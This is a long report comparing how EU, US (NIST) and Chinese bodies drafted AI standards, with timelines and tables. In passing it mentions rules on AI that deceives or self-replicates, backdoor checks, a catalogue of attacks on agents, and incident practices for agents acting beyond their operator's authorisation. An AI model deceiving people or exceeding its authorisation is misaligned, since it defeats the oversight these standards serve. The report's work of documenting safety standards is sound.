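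The Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025 with a new one, M/613. The new request kept the same ten subjects but changed the deadline and aligned the detailed requirements with the final Act.

Sources disagree about the new date. Slides from the JTC 21 secretariat, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give August 2026. The first article of the legal text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), gives 31 August 2025. The 2025 date is unlikely to be a typing error, because the decision repeats it as the deadline for the final report. The secretariat may have confused it with the date when the high-risk rules would start to apply, which the slides also list as August 2026.

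The new deadline was less than ten weeks away. The decision gave CEN and CENELEC two months to update their work programme, leaving about a week before the standards were due. It also required a progress report every three months, so the first would have come after the final report.

CEN-CENELEC had already announced in April 2025 that the standards would not be ready until 2026. That month Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, wrote that they were scheduled for August 2025, so the August date was public well before the Commission made it official. The Commission said it extended the deadline because the subjects were technically complex and new. But it had little reason to expect the committee to meet the new date, and the original deadline of April 2025 is the fairer measure of how late the standards are.

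In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will presumably have to extend or replace it for any harmonised standard that JTC 21 adopts after that.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

JTC 21 seemed to have a shortcut for quality management, one of the ten subjects, because SC 42's ISO/IEC 42001 came out 16 months before the first deadline.

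CEN and CENELEC later took ISO/IEC 42001 from a European enquiry to a national edition in less than six months. If they had started when the international standard came out, they could have had a European text by mid-2024. JTC 21 instead wrote EN 18286, which arrived about two years after that.

The obstacle was legal, because the Commission's decision lets CEN and CENELEC base harmonised standards on ISO or IEC texts only if they are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations, and with the EU's values. According to adamleonsmith's newsletter post on the new standard, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final Act.

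ISO 9001, the best-known quality management standard, includes customers' expectations in its definition of quality, whereas the CEN-CENELEC draft of EN 18286 defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. A recruitment tool that quickly narrows applications down to ten can satisfy employers and still fail the European definition if it does so by rejecting older applicants.

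The Act's concept of risk also centres on harm to other people. The Commission defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. JTC 21's risk management standard leaves out risks to the organisation itself, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). For a hospital's triage software, the standard would cover the risk that a patient waits too long but not the risk that the hospital loses a lawsuit.

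Another problem is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation select its safeguards from a list of controls. A harmonised standard can't give providers that freedom, as adamleonsmith explains. If it did, two providers could do quite different things and both claim the presumption of conformity.

JTC 21 could not get around this by writing a short European standard that pointed to the ISO text. Under the Commission's rules, a clause that only refers to another standard may not claim to cover the legal requirements that the other standard addresses. The draft of EN 18286 has no normative references, so a company needs no other standard to follow it.

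The draft still takes its definitions of machine learning terms such as "training" and "prediction" from SC 42's terminology standard. The definitions that determine who has which legal duties, such as "AI system", "provider" and "serious incident", come from the Act. An annex matches the clauses of EN 18286 with those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already follows the international standard can see what it still has to add.

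JTC 21 made a similar choice in 2024. It turned down joint development with ISO and IEC for two key standards that the Act called for, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). This gave the Europeans control over the text but ruled out a parallel vote with ISO. JTC 21 and SC 42 do work together on some supporting documents, such as the logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, with SC 42 in the lead.

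### EN 18286: quality management

JTC 21 approved the project for its own quality management standard in October 2024, five months after the AI Office's finding. The dates of the later stages come from adamleonsmith, the CEN-CENELEC catalogue and Digital Policy Alert.

| Stage | Date | Months since the request | Months since the enquiry opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation request | 22 May 2023 | 0 | |
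| Project approved | October 2024 | 16 to 17 | |
| Enquiry opens | 30 October 2025 | 29 | 0 |
| Enquiry closes | 22 January 2026 | 32 | 3 |
| Formal vote closes | 11 June 2026 | 37 | 7 |
| Adoption | 12 July 2026 | 38 | 8 |
| Citation (Implementing Decision 2026/2274) | 14 October 2026 | 41 | 11½ |

The standard took nearly 38 months from the request to adoption and nearly 41 to citation in the *Official Journal*. JTC 21 finished it more than 14 months after the first deadline and more than 10 months after the second.

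About 40% of the 41 months passed before the project existed. For much of that time the Commission had not yet ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 did not finish until seven months after the request. The law was not final either. This early period is therefore weak evidence of how fast the committee drafts.

JTC 21 moved quickly once it had a project. Adoption came about 21 months after approval, roughly half the time ISO/IEC 42001 took. The experts reached the enquiry in a year or slightly more, and they had two published management system standards to borrow from.

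The last stages of EN 18286 were also quick. The committee dealt with the comments and the members finished voting within 20 weeks of the end of the enquiry. ISO/IEC 42001 took nearly twice as long after its enquiry just to reach the final vote. The formal vote on EN 18286 finished nearly six months before the due date in the CEN-CENELEC catalogue, 2 December 2026. The measures of October 2025 may have helped, but with only one finished standard it is hard to separate their effect from the advantage of having texts to build on.

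The JTC 21 secretariat told the Council in 2025 that the AI Office was assessing the drafts continuously, so the Commission already had assessments to draw on when it began its three-month check before citation.

A company that follows EN 18286 gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. Articles 9 to 15, which cover the AI system itself, need other standards. The draft therefore lets a provider show compliance with those articles through cited standards where they exist, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself), other published standards, or its own technical solution. For example, it describes a maker of fall detectors that relies on its own detailed risk assessment. Until more standards are available, most providers of high-risk systems will have to do something similar.

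### prEN 18228: risk management

The standard for Article 9, on risk management, started earlier, on 9 April 2024 according to DIN, but is well behind. The enquiry in Finland opened on 10 May 2026, according to *prEN 18228* (2026), the consultation page of the Finnish standards body SFS.

| | EN 18286 | prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Project begins | October 2024 | 9 April 2024 |
| Enquiry opens | 30 October 2025 | 10 May 2026 |
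| Months from project to enquiry | 12 to 13 | 25 |
| Months from request to enquiry | 29 | 36 |

The risk standard took about twice as long to reach the public. Its subject leaves more room for disagreement. EN 18286 mostly sets out which procedures a company should have, while prEN 18228 has to explain how to identify hazards to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate the risks, and control them. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The maker of a recruitment tool, for example, would have to decide in advance how much difference between the rejection rates of men and women it will tolerate, and why.

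ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported in December that the working group was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft. The group was also still reviewing the scope to clarify which organisations the standard applies to. It aimed to finish the draft by mid-December, but the enquiry opened nearly five months later. The Commission's checks may explain part of the gap, since its representatives had told the committee in November that they would check every requested standard before its enquiry.

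The delay also affects the quality standard, EN 18286, because its October 2025 draft took the definitions of "risk", "harm" and "severity" from the risk standard, prEN 18228. At the time, prEN 18228 was a working draft that the public could not read. If comments on it change those definitions, JTC 21 will have to either revise a standard that the EU has already cited or keep two versions of the definitions.

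If prEN 18228 moves as fast from here as EN 18286 did, CEN and CENELEC will adopt it around 20 January 2027, about five weeks before the request expires, and the EU will cite it in late April. This may be optimistic, because the German public could comment on a German and English edition from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN (2026), two months after the Finnish consultation had closed. If the working group has to wait for those comments, a January adoption looks unlikely.

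### The other eight subjects

As of October 2026, the standards for the remaining subjects were all still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which is kept up to date. It adds that the Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose AI models.

The table below combines ETUC's account from December 2025 with 2026 entries from Portail Qualité (Luxembourg's public website on standards and quality) and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

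| Subject (article of the Act) | Document | Enquiry planned, as of December 2025 | Latest detailed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets (10) | A datasets standard, and prEN 18283 on bias | – | Working drafts due in late 2025 or early 2026 |
| Logging (12) | prEN 18229-1 | 23 January 2026 | Not published by June 2026 |
| Transparency (13) | prEN 18229-2 | 23 January 2026, within 18229-1 | Now a separate part, in development |
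| Human oversight (14) | prEN 18229-3 | 23 January 2026, within 18229-1 | Now a separate part, in development |
| Accuracy (15) | First planned as prEN 18229-2 | 11 February 2026 | Committee ballot, December 2025 |
| Robustness (15) | First planned as prEN 18229-2 | 11 February 2026 | Committee ballot, December 2025 |
| Cybersecurity (15) | prEN 18282 | – | Redrafting after Commission review, December 2025 |
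| Conformity assessment (43) | A framework standard | By February 2026 | Draft due December 2025 |

In December 2025 the trustworthiness standard, prEN 18229, had two parts. The first covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second covered accuracy and robustness. By 2026 logging, transparency and human oversight each had a separate part. It is unclear whether the January enquiry planned for the original first part ever opened.

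The numbers changed meaning as well. In December 2025 the number 18229-2 meant accuracy and robustness, and in 2026 it meant transparency.

The Commission influenced the cybersecurity standard before any vote. It reviewed a working draft and listed the improvements needed before the standard could give a presumption of conformity. The drafting team responded with what ETUC called a comprehensive redrafting, and another round of comments followed, due to last until the end of January 2026. The review delayed the enquiry, but it may have been worth it, because an objection after the formal vote would have caused a longer delay.

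SC 42 is responsible for some of the missing pieces. The robustness work draws on ISO/IEC 24029-3, a project on statistical methods for testing neural networks, which was at the enquiry stage in December 2025. For accuracy, JTC 21 is writing its own test methods for computer vision (prEN 18281), while SC 42 leads on language systems with ISO/IEC 23282, which is also running late.

JTC 21 has meanwhile completed other work. Portail Qualité lists a 2026 European standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists and a 2025 technical report on environmentally sustainable AI. Neither covers any of the ten subjects in the request, so counting JTC 21's publications would overstate its progress on them.

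In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### How the missing standards changed the law

The original plan gave companies about 15 months to prepare, since the standards were due by April 2025 and most high-risk rules would apply from 2 August 2026. Companies could have used that time to read the standards, change their procedures and test their systems.

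That plan had failed by the autumn of 2025, because JTC 21 had only just sent its first draft out for comment. The Commission had told Kroet in April that it might offer "temporary alternative solutions". On 19 November 2025 it proposed changing the Act itself, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would apply only once standards or other support tools were available, so the committee's progress would have helped to decide when those rules took effect.

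Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final Digital Omnibus on AI, set these:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety parts of products that EU product law already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

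The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, although European Parliament Research gives 29 May as the adoption date. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the original dates. Without it, the rules for sensitive uses would have started to apply ten weeks before the EU had cited any standard.

The lawmakers named late standards as one reason for the postponement. The common specifications and guidance that the Commission could have used while standards were missing were also late, as were the national authorities that have to supervise companies and the arrangements for checking high-risk systems before sale. The EU might have had to delay some of the rules even if JTC 21 had met its deadline.

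The new dates do not restore the original 15 months for every standard. EN 18286 has more than 13 months between its citation and December 2027. The EU cited it eleven and a half months after its enquiry opened. At that pace, the risk management standard would have about seven months, and any standard whose enquiry opens after about 18 December 2026 would miss the December 2027 date. Because the dates are fixed, the rules would apply anyway, and companies would again have to work out for themselves how to comply.

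The Omnibus also changed the law that the standards have to match. For example, a simplified way of meeting the quality management obligation is now open to all small and medium-sized companies, not only the smallest. Members had finished voting on EN 18286, the quality management standard, a month before the date of the Omnibus. ETUC's newsletter had expected the Omnibus to have little effect on JTC 21's work, and most of the requirements behind the standards did stay the same.

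The new regulation will also add to the standards waiting to be written. The lawmakers want the Commission to request further standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and an older product law, so that manufacturers can follow one set of requirements instead of two. These standards should build on those the EU has already cited, but it has cited none yet for most subjects. Much of this work therefore can't properly begin until JTC 21 has finished the first set, and the rules for these products apply from August 2028.

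## Project records: NIST in the United States

NIST issues its guidance without a vote, so the agency decides when a document is finished. Any consensus standards on the same subject come later, from private American bodies and international committees such as SC 42. According to NIST's *Super intelligence*, an overview of its current work, the agency supports the development of voluntary, market-driven international standards.

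NIST development times therefore measure something different from ISO/IEC ones. A NIST time usually runs from an instruction by Congress or the President to one agency's approval of the text, while an ISO/IEC time runs from a vote to the text's acceptance by most of the voting countries. NIST may finish in nine months without any evidence that other governments, or even American companies, agree with the text.

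### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a bank that screens loan applicants with AI would make someone responsible for the system, work out whom it could harm, test how often it gets decisions wrong, and then decide what to fix first.

Congress ordered the framework and gave NIST two years to produce it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence act.

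| Stage | Date | Months since the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate becomes law | 1 January 2021 | 0 |
| Request for information | 29 July 2021 | 7 |
| Concept paper | 13 December 2021 | 11 |
| First draft | 17 March 2022 | 14½ |
| Second draft | 18 August 2022 | 19½ |
| Version 1.0 released | 26 January 2023 | 25 |

NIST missed the deadline by 25 days. More than a quarter of the time had passed before it first asked for public input. It then held four written consultations of six or seven weeks each, and three workshops. The consultations total about 25 weeks, close to the 28 weeks that countries probably had to consider drafts of ISO/IEC 42001.

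### The generative AI profile

AI 600-1 applies the framework to generative AI. It lists risks that these systems create or worsen, such as confident false statements, and suggests actions under each of the four functions.

President Biden ordered the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 and gave NIST 270 days to produce it. NIST released a draft with about 400 suggested actions on 29 April 2024. CIO Dive reported that a public working group of 2,500 members had provided input. Comments closed on 2 June, and NIST released the final version on 26 July. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) notes that this was the last day allowed. The final version had roughly half as many actions as the draft, so the staff made large cuts within eight weeks of the comment deadline.

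| Clock starts at | Framework: months to release | AI 600-1: months to release |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 25 | 9 |
| First public work | 18 | 13 |
| First full draft | 10 | 3 |

Public work on AI 600-1 began in June 2023, when the Commerce Department announced the working group. The official nine months leave out the four months between that announcement and the order that mandated the document.

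NIST also had less to invent the second time, because the four functions and the idea of a "profile" that adapts them to one kind of system already existed. It published one draft of the profile, whereas the framework went through a concept paper and two drafts. The deadline probably mattered too, but the framework also had one, so that alone can't explain the difference.

### The AI 800 series: two reports and two unfinished drafts

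The same executive order covered guidelines on misuse, which became AI 800-1. They concern "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that someone could use to cause serious harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack or making a weapon. According to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), NIST finished AI 600-1 on 26 July 2024 but released AI 800-1 that day only as a first draft, with comments open until 9 September.

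More than 70 experts from companies, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025, and its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the changes. NIST added appendices on measuring misuse risk, on chemical and biological risk, and on cybersecurity. It also clarified how the guidelines apply to open models and put more weight on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. For example, a model that explains a well-known software flaw adds little risk if a web search turns up the same explanation.

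Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and the document seems to have stopped there.

AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a language model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers. The first draft came out on 30 January 2026 with a 60-day comment period and is mainly for the technical staff who run such tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST calls the practices preliminary and asks which are already established and which are only emerging.

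This is where the series and its newest relative stood in early December 2026:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing misuse risk | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Benchmark evaluations of language models | First draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for evaluation results | Published 17 February 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Published 6 March 2026 |
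| SP 2400-801 | Measuring "uplift", the help people get from an AI system | First draft, 24 November 2026 |

AI 800-1 and AI 800-2 are probably still drafts, though the evidence is not conclusive. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) described AI 800-2 as a draft and did not mention AI 800-1. NIST's news list from early December onward shows no final version of either, but the list is incomplete, since it also omits the January draft of AI 800-2.

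The two finished documents are reports. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse test results. AI 800-4 collects findings from workshops and published research on the difficulties of monitoring. Such reports are easier to finish than guidelines because nobody has to agree on what companies should do.

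The uplift draft has the longest comment period of the three, at 90 days. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives 22 February 2027 as the closing date, so NIST would have to revise the draft within weeks to publish a final version before that spring.

NIST's finished guidance took an average of 17 months (25 for the framework and nine for AI 600-1). That average excludes AI 800-1, which was still unfinished in December 2026, 37 months after its mandate.

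### What changed with the administrations

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1. The formal notice, NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document*, had described the draft as a response to that order. The draft therefore lacked its original legal basis for most of the comment period.

The NIST unit that wrote AI 800-1, the US AI Safety Institute, also changed. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on American competitiveness. These changes probably stalled AI 800-1, but the only evidence is the timing. Models were also changing quickly, and the staff may have preferred to start on newer topics.

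AI 600-1 came from the same order but outlasted it. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026), by the head of NIST's division for AI research, measurement and standards, still listed it among the main guidance documents. NIST had finished AI 600-1 six months before the revocation, and a published document doesn't need further approval to stay available.

The 2023 framework is also still in use, but it is due for revision. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommends over 90 policy actions, more than 25 of which name NIST. One is to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Eight months later NIST still listed the revised framework among its future products, and in mid-2026 Schlenoff's slides linked to the original text. Deleting a few topics should take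 little drafting, so the long wait suggests either a broader revision or a low priority.

In November 2024, NIST approved the public release of a draft report on how to evaluate whether AI standards have any effect, numbered AI 100-7. It had not released the draft by June 2025, when *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2025) appeared online as a preprint. What seems to be the same report came out in 2026 as a contractor report in a different NIST series. None of these versions gives a reason for the delay.

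On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which directs agencies to say "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The subject matter is the same, but the numbering has changed, so the uplift draft is SP 2400-801, not AI 800-5. NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems was AI 100-2 in its 2025 edition and is SP 2400-102 in the 2026 draft. As with SC 42's renumbered projects, this makes documents harder to trace.

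### The Zero Drafts pilot

NIST's Zero Drafts pilot is an attempt to help other bodies write consensus standards faster. A zero draft is a nearly complete text that NIST prepares with public input and then gives to a standards body as the starting point for a project. People who work on AI standards had told NIST that they needed standards quickly and that the committees needed a much wider range of expertise. Because more participants normally make a committee slower, NIST hopes to collect this wider input before the formal process begins.

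The pilot has four steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which should come first.
2. It publishes an outline or concept paper for each chosen topic.
3. After comments on the outline it writes a full draft, and revises that after more comments.
4. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal.

The idea for the Zero Drafts pilot first came up at a NIST symposium in September 2024, according to CADE's *NIST launches AI standards ‘Zero Drafts’ pilot project*, and the pilot began in March 2025. NIST offered four topics and took up two, testing and documentation. The other two were the labelling and detection of AI-generated content, and a common vocabulary for the parts of AI systems.

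| Step | Testing | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Outline published | July 2025 | 12 September 2025 |
| Comments on outline close | 12 September 2025 | 17 October 2025 |
| Full draft published | Not by 30 July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Comments on full draft close | – | 16 September 2026 |

The documentation dates for 2025 come from Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation for proposed zero draft*. Some NIST slides refer to two released "zero drafts", but in July 2026 the testing text was still an outline.

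**Testing.** NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a general framework without detailed test methods because, according to NIST staff, the field is moving too fast to standardise them. An appendix would describe current methods. The framework would define terms that people use loosely. For example, a software supplier verifies a system by checking it against the client's specifications, while the client validates it by checking that it does the job the business needs. A system can pass verification but fail validation if the specifications were wrong. Leaving out detailed methods makes the text less likely to go out of date, but a company that wants to know how to test a chatbot would get definitions and a way of planning, but no test procedure.

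In August 2026 NIST also published a draft method for building custom evaluations, the "TEVV-Athlon" (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). It is separate from the testing zero draft and does not replace it.

**Documentation.** *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is the first full draft. It provides templates for describing datasets and models to the public and lists the fields that developers should or could fill in. If two companies used the same template, a buyer could compare their models line by line. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) adds that smaller organisations could use the templates instead of designing their own.

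Before the draft can become a standard, NIST has to revise it, and NIST has said that the next version may be the last. The text then goes to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it and SC 42 approves the project, the normal process applies, and other countries can rewrite any part of it. NIST expects to have no more influence at that point than any other contributor, and it does not plan to maintain the text. As of early December 2026, NIST had not announced a submission.

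The pilot has not saved time yet. After 21 months, it has produced one full draft and no approved project. It could still save time later, because a good draft would shorten the stage between project approval and enquiry, which took 20 months for SC 42's logging standard.

Suppose NIST submits the documentation draft in January 2027 and SC 42 approves the project in April. If the United States had instead proposed the project in March 2025 without a draft, SC 42 would have approved it around June 2025, and at the committee's median of 40 months the project would finish in October 2028. To match that date, SC 42 would have to publish the NIST text within 18 months of approval, 22 months faster than the median. None of the finished projects in the earlier sample took less than 28 months.

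This is somewhat unfair to the pilot, because ordinary proposals also need preparation, which the official times omit. ISO/IEC 42001 took 50 months from its first study to publication. With the same 50 months from March 2025, SC 42 would have until May 2029, which is 25 months after approval. That schedule is more realistic but still faster than anything in the sample.

SC 42's official record would probably show an improvement either way, because it would count time only from April 2027 and leave out two years of American drafting. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by the pilot's lead, Dunietz, leaves open whether the process can speed up standards or broaden participation. Broader participation may be worth some delay, but NIST would need to show that people who don't normally join committees took part and changed the text.

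### AI agents

NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Schlenoff's presentation, rules designed for older, predictive AI are "brittle" when applied to agents, and no consensus standards for agents exist yet. SC 42's catalogue had no project with agents in its title in June 2026, which is consistent with that account.

Through the initiative, NIST wants to help industry write standards, support open protocols that let agents work together, and pay for research on security and identity. Most of the resulting work is at an early stage:

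- **Identity and authorisation.** When an agent logs in to a company's systems, the company needs to know whose agent it is and what it may do. NIST published a concept paper in February 2026 and received more than 600 emails about it. Many respondents wanted NIST to build on existing protocols. The next steps are a summary of the comments and a project description, and the practice guide itself comes after those.
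- **Security guidelines.** A request for information had drawn about 400 submissions by late March 2026. At that point the guidelines were still "upcoming".
- **Control overlays.** These are selections from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, adapted to particular uses of AI. ExecutiveGov reported on a concept paper that included both single agents and groups of agents, and NIST published a draft outline in January 2026.
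- **Attacks on agents.** The new edition of the attack catalogue focuses on agents. NIST (2026) released the draft on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December.

One document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), is further along and came out as version 1.0 in October 2026. NIST produced it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency responsible for protecting civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and covers cases where an agent does something its operator did not intend or authorise.

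## Project records: China's TC260

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, put a quickly produced text on generative AI into use in early 2024, then spent more than a year turning it into a national standard, which took effect in November 2025. NIST, by contrast, gives its zero drafts to a committee before any company has to use them.

### Three kinds of document

SESEC (2025), a project that the European Commission co-finances to follow Chinese standards, lists the kinds of AI document that TC260 writes:

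- **National standards**, whether GB or GB/T, require an open call for organisations to join the drafting. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issues them jointly with the Standardization Administration of China (SAC).
- **Technical documents** need no open call, and TC260 may later turn one into a national standard.
- **Practice guides** advise companies on how to apply a technology safely.

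By early 2025 TC260 had published 12 recommended national standards on AI security, three guides and one technical document, so it had tried the route from technical document to national standard only once.

In January 2025 TC260 also published a draft plan, the AI Security Standards System (V1.0). It sorts standards by the risks in a governance framework that TC260 released in September 2024. These include risks within the AI system itself, including its models and data, and risks from its use, such as physical harm or effects on what people believe. The plan also gives each standard's purpose and progress, so companies can see what to expect.

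### The standard for generative AI services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. Providers that have to file their service with the authorities must carry out a security assessment, but companies had no agreed method for doing one. According to SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements*, TC260 chose a technical document because companies urgently needed a way to comply.

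The dates below come from Digital Policy Alert and CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents. Durations are rounded to the nearest half month.

| Event | Date | Months since first draft | Months since call for drafters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft of the technical document | 11 October 2023 | 0 | |
| Technical document released (TC260-003) | 29 February 2024 | 4½ | |
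| Call for drafters of the national standard | 4 March 2024 | 5 | 0 |
| Draft national standard opens for comment | 23 May 2024 | 7½ | 2½ |
| Comments close | 22 July 2024 | 9½ | 4½ |
| Issued as GB/T 45654-2025 | 25 April 2025 | 18½ | 13½ |
| Published online | 30 June 2025 | 20½ | 16 |
| In effect | 1 November 2025 | 24½ | 20 |

The 4½ months for the technical document are a minimum, because TC260 must have started writing it before October 2023. Companies had a usable test six to seven months after the Interim Measures took effect. The document then served as the formal reference for 20 months, until the national standard replaced it.

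The call for drafters is the closest public equivalent of a project approval date. The national standard was issued 13½ months after that call, but the drafters began with a finished text. Consultation took 60 days, and another nine months passed before the standard was issued. Some of those nine months probably went into the pilot trials that SESEC (2024) describes, in which companies assessed themselves against the draft with help from a support group.

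TC260 put the text of SAMR and SAC's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) online 66 days after the standard was issued, which left companies four months to prepare instead of six. Some could read it sooner, since MLex, a regulatory news service, had a copy in May.

### What changed between versions

TC260's technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, copyright infringement and, in sensitive uses such as medical information, seriously wrong answers. CSET believes these standards mainly reflect the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

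The assessment consists mainly of tests with pass marks. A chatbot provider builds a bank of about 2,000 questions, draws at least 1,000, and checks that at least 90% of the answers are free of all 31 risks. The provider also tests refusals. If it draws 300 questions that the model ought to refuse, the model must refuse at least 285. If it draws 300 that the model ought to answer, including some about China's political system and history, the model may refuse no more than 15.

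These pass marks are the same in the technical document, the draft national standard and the final one. Many of the other rules changed, as CSET's translations of the four versions show:

| Subject | Draft, October 2023 | Technical document, February 2024 | Draft standard, May 2024 | Final standard, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data source with over 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | Blacklist it | Do not collect or use it | Same | Same |
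| Errors in the output | None allowed | Take measures to reduce them | Same | Same |
| Underlying model | Must be on file with the regulator | Same, for third-party models | No rule | No rule |
| Deception, self-replication, weapons | No rule | Pay close attention | No rule | No rule |
| Supply of chips and software | No rule | Assess its security | Same | No rule |
| Users who keep entering illegal content | No rule | Suspend after three times in a row or five in a day | Provider sets the number | Same |
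| Time for data annotators | Must be adequate | Same | Same | No rule |
| Summary of copyright material in the training data | Recommended | Same | Same | No rule |
| Models that run on the user's device | No rule | No rule | No rule | Security module and updates |

The first round of changes followed a consultation of only two weeks and mostly made the rules easier to meet. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) stated that output "shall not contain erroneous content", which no provider of a language model could guarantee. It also required providers to file again after major model updates, while the released version required only a new in-house assessment. But TC260 also added requirements that nobody had been able to comment on in October, including the rules on chips and on AI that could deceive people or help to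 create biological weapons.

The rule on deception and weapons lasted less than three months in drafting. SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) omitted it, along with the rule about filed models and most of the instructions for writing and signing the assessment report. There was no public consultation between the two versions, so the cuts came from inside the drafting process. New drafters had joined in March, and some may have objected. The drafters may also have thought that filing duties belonged in regulations, not in a recommended standard.

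The 60-day consultation and the trials came before the last round. SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) dropped the assessment of the chip supply chain, the time allowance for annotators and the recommended copyright summary. It added rules for models on phones and other devices, and checks for backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that an attacker can trigger. The biggest addition was to the appendix on how to carry out the assessment, which grew from 4 pages to about 25 in translation and now specifies which records to look at and what counts as a pass.

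These later changes look like the result of companies trying out the draft, though the public record does not link any of them to a particular comment. Two of the deleted rules protected annotators and authors, and no organisation representing either group is listed as a drafter.

### Who drafts and who gets to comment

The final standard lists 41 drafting organisations. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state institute that also serves as TC260's secretariat, is first, and the national computer emergency response centre is second. Others include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, universities such as Tsinghua and Fudan, and companies that the standard applies to, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. About two dozen of the 41 had also worked on the technical document, which had 35 drafting organisations.

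The call for drafters was meant to widen that group. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Call for Participation in Standard Compilation for Generative AI Services* gives the call's purpose as more openness and fairness, but organisations could apply only from 4 to 8 March 2024. SESEC saw the call as an opportunity for foreign companies, but none appears on the final list.

Foreign companies did have other ways to take part. Before the technical document was released, TC260 held several closed-door sessions where Chinese and foreign companies could question the drafters. Companies had to send formal comments separately by email. SESEC reports that a few foreign companies objected or disagreed strongly, but does not specify what they objected to.

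The time for written comments depends on the kind of text:

| Text | Comment period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Technical document on generative AI services | 11 to 25 October 2023 | 14 |
| Draft national standard on pre-training data | 3 April to 2 June 2024 | 60 |
| Draft national standard on generative AI services | 23 May to 22 July 2024 | 60 |
| AI Security Standards System (V1.0) | 26 January to 21 February 2025 | 26 |
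| Practice guides on AI browsers and agent interaction | 29 July to 12 August 2026 | 14 |

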